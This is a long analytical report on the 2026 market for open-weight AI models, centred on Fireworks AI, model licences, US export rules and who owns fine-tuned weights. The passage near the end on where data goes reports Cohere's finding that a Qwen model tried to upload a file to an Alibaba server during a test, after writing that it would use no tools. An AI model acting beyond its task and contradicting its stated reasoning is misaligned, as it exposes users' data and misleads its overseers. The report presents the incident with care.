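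Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a related pattern in which the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" and open models are always catching up. That is a problem for companies like Cursor, whose customers want the newest abilities, but it matters less to the retailer. If the retailer's assistant already sorts 99 requests in 100 correctly, a better model could correct at most one more, so the retailer may be happy to keep its old model for years.

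### Which tasks suit which kind of model

Owning a model works best for a task that comes up thousands of times a day, changes little from year to year, and has answers the company can check reliably. The company should also have examples of good work that no AI lab has seen. Sorting shoppers' requests meets all these conditions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation.

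Coding is varied and difficult, but it was a good candidate for a specialized model because software can check much of the result automatically. That let Cursor grade an enormous number of attempts. A law firm can't check a contract by running it, so it would need lawyers to mark the drafts or a second model whose judgment the lawyers trusted. Either would limit how much training the firm could do.

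Closed models have the advantage when requests are rare or unlike one another, because a company then has few examples to train its own model on. They also lead on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It found that both kinds of model could handle tasks of up to eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models reached each level about 4.4 months after closed ones. A company that needs the longest tasks done now therefore has to rent a closed model, though it may be able to use an open one if it can wait a few months.

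Whether Fable 5 is worth its higher price also depends on what a failure costs. On CursorBench 3.1, Fable 5 at its highest effort scored 9.7 points more than Composer 2.5 and cost $17.47 more per task. If each point means one more task solved per hundred, each extra success costs about $180. That is worth paying if a programmer would need half a day to fix the failure, but not if the fix would take ten minutes. A developer could also try Composer 2.5 first on every task and use Fable 5 only after a failure, which would cost about $7.20 per task on average. The average would be higher if the tasks Composer fails are also the longest ones, and the developer would have to notice each failure.

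## Are companies moving from rented models to their own?

Companies used far more open-weight models in 2026 than in 2025, mainly to save money. There is much less evidence that they are training their own models. Most of it comes from Fireworks, which seems to have used more than one definition of a specialized model. Companies are also spending more than ever on closed models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it was a year earlier.

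### Three ways to use an open model

A company can use an open model without owning one in Fireworks's sense. If the retailer decided that its OpenAI bill was too high, it could switch its assistant to an unmodified GLM 5.3 and pay Fireworks by the token. It would still be renting a general model, but from a cheaper supplier. Hebbia used Fireworks mainly this way, according to Sacra's *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia*. It wanted new models such as DeepSeek's on the day they came out.

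The retailer could instead fine-tune GLM on its archive, which is what Lin Qiao means by owning intelligence. Cursor, Notion and Cresta have done this. OpenEvidence, a medical software company, has too, and its fine-tuned models handle billions of calls a week on Baseten, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

A company could also use both closed and open models and route each request to one of them. Decagon, which makes customer service software, combines closed models from OpenAI and other labs with open ones that it runs on Together AI. Fireworks sells a router, FireRouter, that sends some coding requests to Claude Opus. Contrary Research's profile of Fireworks AI reports that 37% of enterprises run five or more models, so one company may be doing all of these things at once.

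Most statistics on open models don't separate fine-tuned models from unchanged ones. Fireworks's figures are unusual because they do.

### What Fireworks counts as specialized

In July 2026, Fireworks AI wrote on its blog that more than 95% of its 40 trillion daily tokens came from models "specialized on customers' proprietary data". In its press release, the company gave the same percentage but said only that the models "have been specialized", which could include models that Fireworks had adapted itself. In September, Fireworks called Ember-1 "a new specialized model", although it was built for coding customers in general. Ember-1 came out too late to affect the July figure, but Fireworks may have been using "specialized" just as broadly then.

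One of the round's investors published a much lower share. Yem's *Fireworks Lights the Fuse on Open Models* gives it as 65% in a sentence that otherwise matches the press release word for word, so one of the two numbers may be a slip or left over from an earlier draft. Yem also puts the daily total at more than 43 trillion tokens. A 65% share of that would be about 28 trillion, compared with at least 38 trillion on Fireworks's figures.

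Fireworks's next disclosure is hard to reconcile with either number. At its first conference, in November, the company said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers' customized models, and that this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, therefore expects the total to be well above 100 trillion. But if customized models had already used 38 trillion in July, more than doubling would have taken them past 76 trillion. If the November figure was just over 40 trillion, the summer figure was below about 20 trillion, or roughly half of all traffic at the time. Fireworks may have counted fewer kinds of model in November than in July, or one of its statements may be wrong.

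Even if the 95% figure is correct, it could come from very few companies. Suppose 100 of Fireworks's roughly 10,000 customers ran their own fine-tuned models and used 380 billion tokens a day each, for a total of 38 trillion. The other 9,900 could share the remaining 2 trillion and use only unchanged models. Each would still average about 200 million tokens a day, three times the retailer's traffic. Specialized models would then account for 95% of the tokens even though only 1% of customers had one.

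Cursor once supplied about half of Fireworks' revenue, The Next Web reported, though Qiao says the customer base is now broader. Co-founder Benny Chen told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that much of Fireworks' early work for Cursor was on Cursor's custom models, including those for editing code. Fireworks also ran Composer 2's practice attempts during training, but it hasn't specified in its announcements whether its daily token total includes tokens generated this way.

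The 95% figure also leaves out most companies that rent models, so it can't show how many companies do. A business that sends all its requests to OpenAI or Anthropic never appears in Fireworks's traffic, while one that wants to train an open model has good reason to use Fireworks.

### How fast Fireworks's traffic has grown

Fireworks AI announced that its daily traffic had nearly tripled since its previous funding round, from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion. This appears to understate its growth. Komo's *How much has Fireworks AI raised?* gives 10 trillion at the time of that round in October 2025, and Contrary Research gives the same number for November. TelecomLive's *As AI industry booms, Lin Qiao, CEO of $4 billion startup*, citing Business Insider, reports that the company reached 15 trillion only the following spring. By about June, Fireworks AI's *Frontier Specialized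 Intelligence* was advertising more than 30 trillion.

| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 140 billion |
| October–November 2025 | 10 trillion |
| Early 2026 | 13 trillion |
| Spring 2026 | 15 trillion |
| May–June 2026 | about 30 trillion |
| July 2026 | more than 40 trillion |

Traffic therefore grew about fourfold in the nine months after the round, with most of the increase in the last few months. Existing heavy users probably accounted for much of the growth, because they had either gained customers or moved to AI agents. Thousands of companies are unlikely to have trained their first models in so short a time.

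Agents can greatly increase token counts even if no new companies adopt AI. When the coding agent described earlier rereads 100,000 tokens of its own history, that one step uses as many tokens as 31 of the retailer's support requests. A task might take dozens of such steps.

### More tokens than Google or OpenAI

When Fireworks announced the round, CNBC compared the company's 40 trillion tokens a day with the traffic that Google and OpenAI report from developers. Google's figure, from May, was about 27 trillion a day, and OpenAI's, from March, was about 22 trillion. These figures count tokens, and one request can contain a few hundred or a few hundred thousand, so they don't establish The Next Web's conclusion that Fireworks handles more requests than either company.

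The dates matter because all three companies were probably growing quickly. In March, Fireworks was probably serving about 15 trillion tokens a day, fewer than OpenAI. In May it was roughly level with Google. By July it had passed both labs' earlier figures, but their traffic may also have grown. The comparison also covers only developers' traffic through the labs' programming interfaces, not people using ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

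Token counts are also a poor measure of value because they count every model's tokens equally. At late-2026 list prices, a million output tokens cost $0.20 from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on Fireworks and $40 from GPT-6.2 Astra. A company would pay 200 times as much for Astra only if it expected much better work.

Fireworks earns about 7 cents per million tokens, based on annualized revenue of $1 billion and traffic of 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about a third of the 20 cents Anthropic charges for cached input to Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of that model's list prices. Fireworks's customers must therefore be using mostly small models, cached text or dedicated chips that they keep busy. The labs handle fewer tokens, according to CNBC's figures, but earn far more money.

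### Why companies looked for cheaper models in 2026

Until the middle of 2026, some companies encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Most business customers pay the labs by usage, so their bills rose as employees and agents used AI more, even when prices stayed the same. The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*, a New York Times article from July, describes executives who had begun to resist these costs but still wanted to expand their use of AI. Vipul Ved Prakash, who runs Together AI, said companies' margins "are being eaten" by closed models.

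Open models improved at the same time. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, a model with abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to The Star, though the measured lag between open and closed models suggests that it didn't fully match them. Lambert calls GLM 5.2 a step change for open models that work as agents, which use the most tokens. Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek for its Copilot assistant.

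Ashwin Sreenivas, a co-founder of Decagon, estimated that a task was five to seven times cheaper to run on Together AI than on a closed model, The Star reported. Together AI processed 10,000 times as many tokens a month as a year earlier, and its annualized revenue reached $1.2 billion. Together AI, like Fireworks, benefits from the belief that companies are moving away from closed models, but its revenue is evidence that companies were doing so.

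A company that switches to an open model to save money doesn't need to train anything, so cost pressure explains the rise of open models better than it explains ownership. According to Activant Capital, Baseten customers who left closed models had reasons besides price. They also complained about limits on how many requests they could send, and about being unable to own the weights or check what the maker had changed.

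### What developers use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of open and closed models through one account. Its published token counts for each model are one of the few public records of what people choose when switching is easy. Open models' share of its traffic rose from 34% in January 2026 to 65% in June, according to a Citi analysis cited by The Star.

Chinese companies made the most heavily used models. In figures that Activant Capital published in August, Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash processed the most tokens over the previous 30 days. MiniMax-M3, also Chinese, processed nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.7. But price seems to have mattered at least as much as openness, since cheap closed models also did well. In the week ending August 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according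 to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

OpenRouter cautions that token volume doesn't translate directly into users or spending. The table below shows how much open models' share of spending could differ from their share of tokens, depending on the ratio of closed to open models' average price per token. The first two ratios are Sreenivas's estimates for Decagon. The third comes from a JP Morgan report, cited in The Star, which found that Chinese models can cost as little as one-fiftieth of what American ones do per token.

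| Closed token costs | Open share of spending, January | Open share of spending, June |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 9% | 27% |
| 7 times as much | 7% | 21% |
| 50 times as much | 1% | 4% |

At each of these ratios, closed models would still have accounted for most spending in June, even with barely a third of the tokens. But open models' share of spending would have roughly tripled or more in five months, so the shift is substantial even after allowing for price.

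The pattern in OpenRouter's data may not extend to large companies. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service built for trying and switching models, while a bank or an insurer is more likely to have a contract with a lab or a cloud provider. The data also doesn't show how many companies have trained a model, because it excludes private fine-tuned models running on Fireworks.

### Where companies spend their money

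Surveys of larger companies in 2025 found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, the venture firm Menlo Ventures (2025) asked companies which models ran their AI applications and weighted the answers by each application's scale. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reported that closed models handled 87% of the work. Only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

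Menlo surveyed 495 buyers for its next report, in December 2025. By then, open models' share had fallen to 11%, from 19% a year earlier, according to State of AI's *Executive Summary*. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed chief information officers around the start of 2026 and ranked the labs differently. According to its report *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78% used OpenAI's models in production, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. For 2026, they expected to spend 53% on OpenAI and 18% each on Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, leaving 11% for all other companies, including every maker of open models. More than a third of the companies surveyed preferred closed models, and that preference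 was growing.

Menlo's survey ranked Anthropic first, and Andreessen Horowitz's ranked OpenAI first. Each firm owns part of the lab it ranked first, and the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the rankings deserve some caution. Yet both surveys found that open models had little more than a tenth of the market, and the two investors had no obvious reason to agree on that. A more serious problem is that both surveys predate the price revolt and the better open models of mid-2026.

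Estimates of total AI spending vary too much to show whether companies are moving from rented models to their own. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found published figures ranging from $37 billion, Menlo's estimate for generative AI in American companies, to $1.478 trillion, Gartner's forecast for the whole AI market. Because these totals cover different markets, a percentage share of one means little when applied to another.

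Many companies never choose a model. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported in December that more than half of enterprise AI spending in 2025 went to finished applications. If the retailer bought its assistant from Decagon, Decagon would decide which requests went to an open model, and the retailer might not know. Software makers such as Decagon and Cursor spread the cost of training over many customers, so they can justify it more easily than the retailer. Specialized models could therefore become common even if most companies never own one.

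The labs' revenue is more recent evidence. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The figures come from the company's filing for a stock market listing, so they are more reliable than a survey. Subscriptions, which individuals buy as well as businesses, made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months, so not all of the money came from businesses. But Sacra notes that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, with an average of about $2.2 million. The customers Anthropic had a year earlier were, in total, spending about nine times as much as they had then.

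Sacra estimates that Fireworks and Together AI, which host open models, had combined annualized revenue of about $2.2 billion in July, or about 3% of Anthropic's $65 billion. That comparison understates the use of open models, because they cost less per token and because Baseten, Amazon and Microsoft host them too. Lambert thinks the large cloud companies probably account for a major part of the market, but he has not seen them publish a breakdown by type of model.

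Two investors in Fireworks's July round, Menlo and Bessemer Venture Partners, already held stakes in Anthropic, so they have also bet on companies renting models. In *Fireworks*, Dholakia, Feinstein and Bondy mention that Bessemer first invested in Anthropic in 2024, while arguing that companies don't want to rent their core intelligence.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In its filing, Anthropic attributes about $600 million in lost revenue to lower prices on new models and to discounts. If customers had used the same amount without these price cuts, growth would have been about 52%, so the cuts explain little of the slowdown. Some customers may have moved work to open models, but others went to a different lab. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing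 legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

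## Who makes the open models, and could the supply stop?

Fireworks depends on other companies to publish the general models that its customers adapt, and most of the best ones come from China. The supply is unlikely to stop completely, because at least ten companies in China, the United States and Europe have published weights. But licences are getting stricter, and new models may come out less often. In November 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and a new US rule restricted the computing power that Chinese labs can rent abroad.

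### The makers in late 2026

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released the weights on November 4 through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July.

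The other large Chinese makers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), MiniMax, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to the site's figures, cited in Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*.

American companies publish models too, but the best of them are less capable. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Nvidia makes the Nemotron models, and Amazon makes Ergo, the most capable American open model by Raschka's measure. Reflection AI, a newer startup, has received about $800 million from Nvidia. It released its first model, Beam, in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In Europe, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large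 3 in December 2025, but had withheld those of Mistral Medium 3 earlier that year.

Meta used to be the best-known source of open models, with its Llama series. It apparently still publishes the weights of some of its current models, called Muse, since Fireworks sells one named Muse Spark Open. But it probably hasn't released the weights of its latest model, Muse Wonder, which Franzen lists among the top models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October. Raschka named Ergo the best American open model six weeks later, and would presumably have named Muse Wonder instead if it were open.

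### Why give away an expensive model?

Companies that publish weights usually hope to sell something else. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). It earned 74% of that from installing models on customers' own machines and the rest from access through its cloud service. Early in 2026, Z.ai raised its cloud prices by 83%, and usage still grew by 400%. The free weights may have attracted some of those customers, but demand for AI was growing everywhere, so the figures don't show how many.

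DeepSeek relies on running its models more cheaply than other hosts can. On August 13, it published new weights for its V4-Pro model and raised its peak price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that other hosts couldn't match its costs, according to leaked notes quoted by Huxiu. The price rise gives those hosts more room to undercut it.

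Nvidia has a simpler motive, since, as Zhou points out, it gains whenever more companies run open models on its chips, even if they pay nothing for the models. Alibaba gains in a similar way because it rents out cloud computing. Open models also let Chinese makers reach customers who would never send their data to a Chinese server. An American bank that wouldn't use Moonshot's own service might run Kimi on Fireworks, though Moonshot earns money from that only if Fireworks pays it.

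The drawback is that makers compete with hosts that sell the same model. When the Kimi K3 weights came out on July 27, seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot, which had paid to train it (Willison, 2026). Makers could be giving up more revenue as open models improve. Huxiu compares their position with that of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which tightened the licences on their free software after cloud providers began selling it as a service.

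### What the licences allow

Kimi K3's licence has a clause aimed at companies like Fireworks. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any company that lets others run or fine-tune models on its service, once the company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Fireworks's revenue is far over that limit. Revenue from every source counts, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even if it has just begun to offer Kimi.

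The table compares this licence with others, mostly as Huxiu described them in August.

| Model | Companies that host models for others | Other commercial users |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Need an agreement above $20 million in total revenue over 12 months | No revenue limit, but very large products must display "Kimi K3" |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Need an agreement above $50 million in total annual revenue | Same limit for coding and office assistants |
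| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Need permission at any size | Coding and office assistants need permission at any size |
| MiniMax M3 | Need permission above $20 million in annual revenue from the product | Same limit; smaller products must display "Built with MiniMax M3" |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | No limit | No limit |
| Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-120b | No limit | No limit |

The models in the last two rows have standard software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0 respectively, which require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Mistral Large 3 also uses Apache 2.0. Nvidia has usually released Nemotron under its own licence, which permits commercial use.

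The retailer could use any of these models for its support assistant. Alibaba's limits on Qwen3.8-Max don't cover shopping tools. Kimi's hosting clause doesn't apply either, because the retailer gives shoppers a finished product, not access to the model. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display Kimi's name, and a large online shop might exceed either threshold. But Moonshot waives this requirement for customers who use the model through a certified partner. Together AI (2026), a Moonshot partner, also lets customers remove the attribution from models they train on Kimi.

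However, Kimi's licence limits where the retailer can move its model from Fireworks. The hosting clause covers derivative works, including fine-tuned versions, so another large host would need its own agreement with Moonshot. The retailer could also run the model itself on rented chips without needing anyone's permission.

Moonshot has begun to use the clause to bring in income. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, though the talks were at an early stage. If Fireworks paid 30% on $100 of Kimi sales and spent $50 serving the model, in line with Sacra's estimate of its gross margin, it would keep $20 instead of $50. Hosts do get something in return. The cloud company DigitalOcean said its agreement with Moonshot includes technical help and early access to the next models.

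Competition among model makers limits how strict their licences can be. In April, MiniMax required written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. Two months later, it allowed most commercial use of M3. Huxiu argues that restrictions like these drive developers away when a model of similar quality is available under an MIT licence.

### Alibaba closes its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, twelve days after Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had not released the model's weights but would soon make smaller versions available (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

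Alibaba has published the weights of its largest model only once, with Qwen3.8-Max in August. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), that was the first model in the Max line with open weights. Alibaba has since gone back to its older policy of selling the largest model and giving away smaller ones. It tightened its terms in steps. Qwen3.8-Max allowed free hosting up to $50 million in revenue, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next required every host to get permission, and Qwen4-Max can't be downloaded.

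Open models lost less than the launch publicity suggested. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) found more mixed results in Alibaba's charts. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. A company that wants the strongest base for a coding model can still download Kimi. The retailer wants a small model, and Alibaba intends to keep publishing those.

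If Moonshot and DeepSeek made the same choice as Alibaba, large specialized models like Cursor's Composer would be harder to build. Fireworks and its competitors can't prevent that choice by contract. Together AI's agreement gives it access at launch to every open-weight model Moonshot releases, but doesn't commit Moonshot to releasing any.

### What the US government has done

The United States hasn't banned companies from using Chinese open models. In June, a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing a firm restricts what American companies can supply to it. It wouldn't by itself stop Fireworks from running weights that DeepSeek had already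 published, but it could complicate a partnership in which the two companies shared technology.

In late November, the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes this to suspicions that AI chips were reaching China, not to Alibaba's models.

Congress is considering narrower bans. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October:

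- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would stop the Defense Department from buying or using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. It also covers models that others derive from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

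The Senate's wording would bar the Defense Department from using Cursor's Composer 2.5 because Cursor trained it from Kimi K2.5, even though Cursor is American and did most of the computing itself. Neither proposal would affect the retailer's assistant for ordinary shoppers. A software company that sold the same assistant to shops and federal agencies would need a second version for the agencies, built on a different base model. Zhou expects some government suppliers to reduce their use of Chinese models even without a general ban.

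Other companies have responded by buying Chinese models from American hosts. Since July, Microsoft's cloud customers have been able to use Kimi K3 through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft handles billing and user access, while Fireworks runs the model.

### Fewer chips and less distillation

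Washington may affect Fireworks more by slowing Chinese labs than by restricting their customers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints, such as the supply of chips for training the next model.

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centers abroad. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as much closer scrutiny of chip sales to foreign data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter,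 that if Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, it would expect to take a year or more between major releases instead of its usual six months.

American labs are also making their models harder for rivals to distill. Anthropic says that companies have distilled Claude on an industrial scale. In October it introduced defenses that, by its own account, cut by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. Reasoning is especially useful for training another model because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, Zhou reports.

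Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the defenses against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. These sources are anonymous, and training runs often fall behind for ordinary reasons. But if the sources are right, open models have stayed close to closed ones partly by training on the closed models' outputs, and the gap could grow even if every maker kept publishing its models.

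Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times that size. Better designs could offset some of the lost computing power.

### Where the data goes and what the weights carry

Running a Chinese model on an American server doesn't by itself send customers' data to China, because the host's software runs the model and the maker has no connection to that software. If the retailer runs Kimi on Fireworks, its shoppers' messages go to Fireworks, whereas they would go to Moonshot if it used Moonshot's own service. In *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, Fireworks AI promises to process data only in the United States for customers who choose that option, and to keep no prompts or answers unless the customer agrees.

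But moving the model to another host doesn't change what it learned in training. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test on Cohere's own systems. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model listed the contents of a folder, checked which file-transfer tools were available and tried to send a short piece of test text to an Alibaba storage account. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

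The upload failed because Cohere had blocked outside connections. The company couldn't tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought the latter was more likely. An Alibaba model may well have been trained on tasks that saved files to Alibaba's cloud. Cohere also sells competing models, so it benefits when customers distrust Qwen.

The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. That is rare for a person chatting with it, but a company whose agents make a million calls a day could see up to ten such attempts daily. The attempts also required tools for running commands. The retailer's assistant only sorts messages and drafts answers, so it can't upload files, but a coding agent that can read a company's private code can. The company can restrict that agent to approved internet addresses, a sensible precaution with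 a model from any country.

Some other faults wouldn't show up in network traffic. A model might write less secure code in certain situations, or give politically slanted answers because of how its maker trained it. Fine-tuning on refund requests wouldn't necessarily remove these problems, and testing only on refund requests wouldn't reveal them.

### What a customer keeps if releases stop

Supporters of open models answer worries about supply by saying that nobody can recall published weights. Kimi K3's licence supports this in practice, since it has no expiry date and no clause letting Moonshot change the terms. Apache 2.0 is firmer because it explicitly grants perpetual, irrevocable permissions. A government could still ban a company from using the model, but the maker can't switch it off. If Alibaba, Moonshot and everyone else stopped publishing models, the retailer would still have its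 base model, adapter, training examples and test.

Running a very large model is much harder than storing a copy. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a company would need 20 H100 chips just to hold them in memory. Fireworks AI says Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 chips. At Fireworks's price of $8.00 an hour for an H100, that would cost about $4.5 million a year. Most customers therefore depend on a host continuing to offer the model. Fireworks retires models from its shared service, with notice, and Fireworks AI (2026) recommends dedicated chips to customers who need the same version for a long time. A specialized model with 27 billion weights can run on one H100 for about $70,000 a year, so its owner depends much less on a host's decisions about which models to offer.

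The customer would also fall further behind the frontier. Without new open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 93 days on December 3, 2026, to 458 days, or about fifteen months, a year later. A company that far behind today would be using a model about as good as the best of early September 2025, such as the original GPT-5.

Losing only the Chinese models would be less serious. On Raschka's scale, a company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo on December 3 would have lost 84 days of progress. It would also have to train and test its model again.

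Slower releases are more likely than either of these. Suppose each new model from one maker starts three months behind the frontier, and its customers switch on the day it comes out. With a release every six months, customers would be three to nine months behind, or six on average, and with a release every twelve months, the range would be three to fifteen months, or nine on average. They could reduce the lag by switching between makers, but that helps less if the same chip rule delays all the Chinese makers.

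A longer lag would hurt a coding company sooner than the retailer, partly because an old model wouldn't know about new programming tools. The coding company could keep training an old base model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, but it would need much more computing power and expertise than most of Fireworks's customers have.

The retailer can prepare for a cutoff at little cost by downloading its base model and adapter now and using the same examples to train a second version on an American or European model. Most of the expense would be staff time for testing that version.

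## What does the customer own, and how safe is it at Fireworks?

A Fireworks customer can download its trained adapter and run it elsewhere, which it couldn't do with a model fine-tuned at OpenAI. The customer's legal rights are less clear, because parts of Fireworks's public terms conflict with how it sells its service. Owning a model also means leaving more with a supplier, including training examples, access keys and the model's weights. In October 2026, hackers broke into Fireworks's systems twice and accessed some of each.

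### Who owns the tuned weights?

Fireworks AI tells customers in its security documentation that they "maintain ownership of their data". The retailer could reasonably take this to cover its archive of conversations. The statement less clearly covers tuned weights, which combine the base model's numbers with the changes from training.

Fireworks's terms of service are less reassuring. Under the spring 2026 version, users do not "possess any rights to data stored by or on behalf of Fireworks" on its servers, according to *Fireworks IP License Over User Content*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. The clause is probably boilerplate, since ConductAtlas counts clauses of the same general type at 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Fireworks revised its terms in July, so customers should check whether the clause still applies.

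The July terms forbid customers to use "any content available on or via the Service" to train AI, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on AI/ML Training Use of Service Content*. Read literally, that would stop the retailer from distilling a large model on Fireworks into a small one. Fireworks is unlikely to intend this, because its own training service supports distillation. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that bans using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis". The retailer might break that rule by comparing how fast its model runs on Fireworks and Together AI.

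None of these clauses mentions tuned weights. Large customers usually negotiate their own contracts, which can override the public terms. The retailer should ask for a contract that says it owns the adapter, any fully trained weights and the saved copies from each training run, though the base model's licence would still limit what it could do with them. The retailer should also keep its own copies because, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the terms, Fireworks can close an account without notice or cause.

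### What a customer can take to another host

Customers can download a LoRA adapter with the same command that downloads a base model. Fireworks AI's *Merging LoRA adapters with base models* shows how to combine the two on the customer's own machine. According to the guide, the merged model may lack the files needed to divide text into tokens, in which case the customer has to copy them over by hand. Fireworks also accepts adapters that customers trained elsewhere if they are in Hugging Face's standard format, which many other hosts can also read.

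That guide covers adapters. A customer that plans to train every weight should confirm with Fireworks beforehand that it can export the result. Cursor didn't need an export because it updated Composer 2's weights outside Fireworks.

The weights are the easiest part to move. The retailer should already have its examples, test and grader. At the new host, it has to load the adapter onto exactly the same base model, choose how many bits to use for each weight, and train a new guessing model if it used one for speculative decoding. If it trains through Fireworks's API, it must also rewrite the code that calls Fireworks. It then has to rerun its test, because rounding differences could change some answers.

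Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* are more explicit than the Fireworks clauses. They provide for customers to use "Fine-Tuned Models that you download for use within your own environment".

A closed lab's contract protects what the customer sends. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets customers keep "all ownership rights in Input", and Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential. But OpenAI keeps the weights of a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the retailer could take its training examples elsewhere but not the model.

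### What Fireworks stores

Fireworks stores little data when a customer only runs a model. According to Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*, prompts to open models and the models' answers exist only in temporary memory while the system handles a request, though prompt caching can keep part of a prompt there for several minutes. Fireworks does log details such as the number of tokens.

There are two exceptions. Fireworks has to store data for its Batch API, which processes large jobs that can wait. Its Responses API, which can keep track of a conversation, also stores messages by default. A developer can turn off message storage for each request, and a company's administrator can block every request that would store data.

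Training leaves more data behind than ordinary use does. The table is based on Fireworks AI's *Secure Training*, which predates the break-ins, and on the retention policy for ordinary use. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through a training run.

| Use | What Fireworks stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | No prompts or answers | – |
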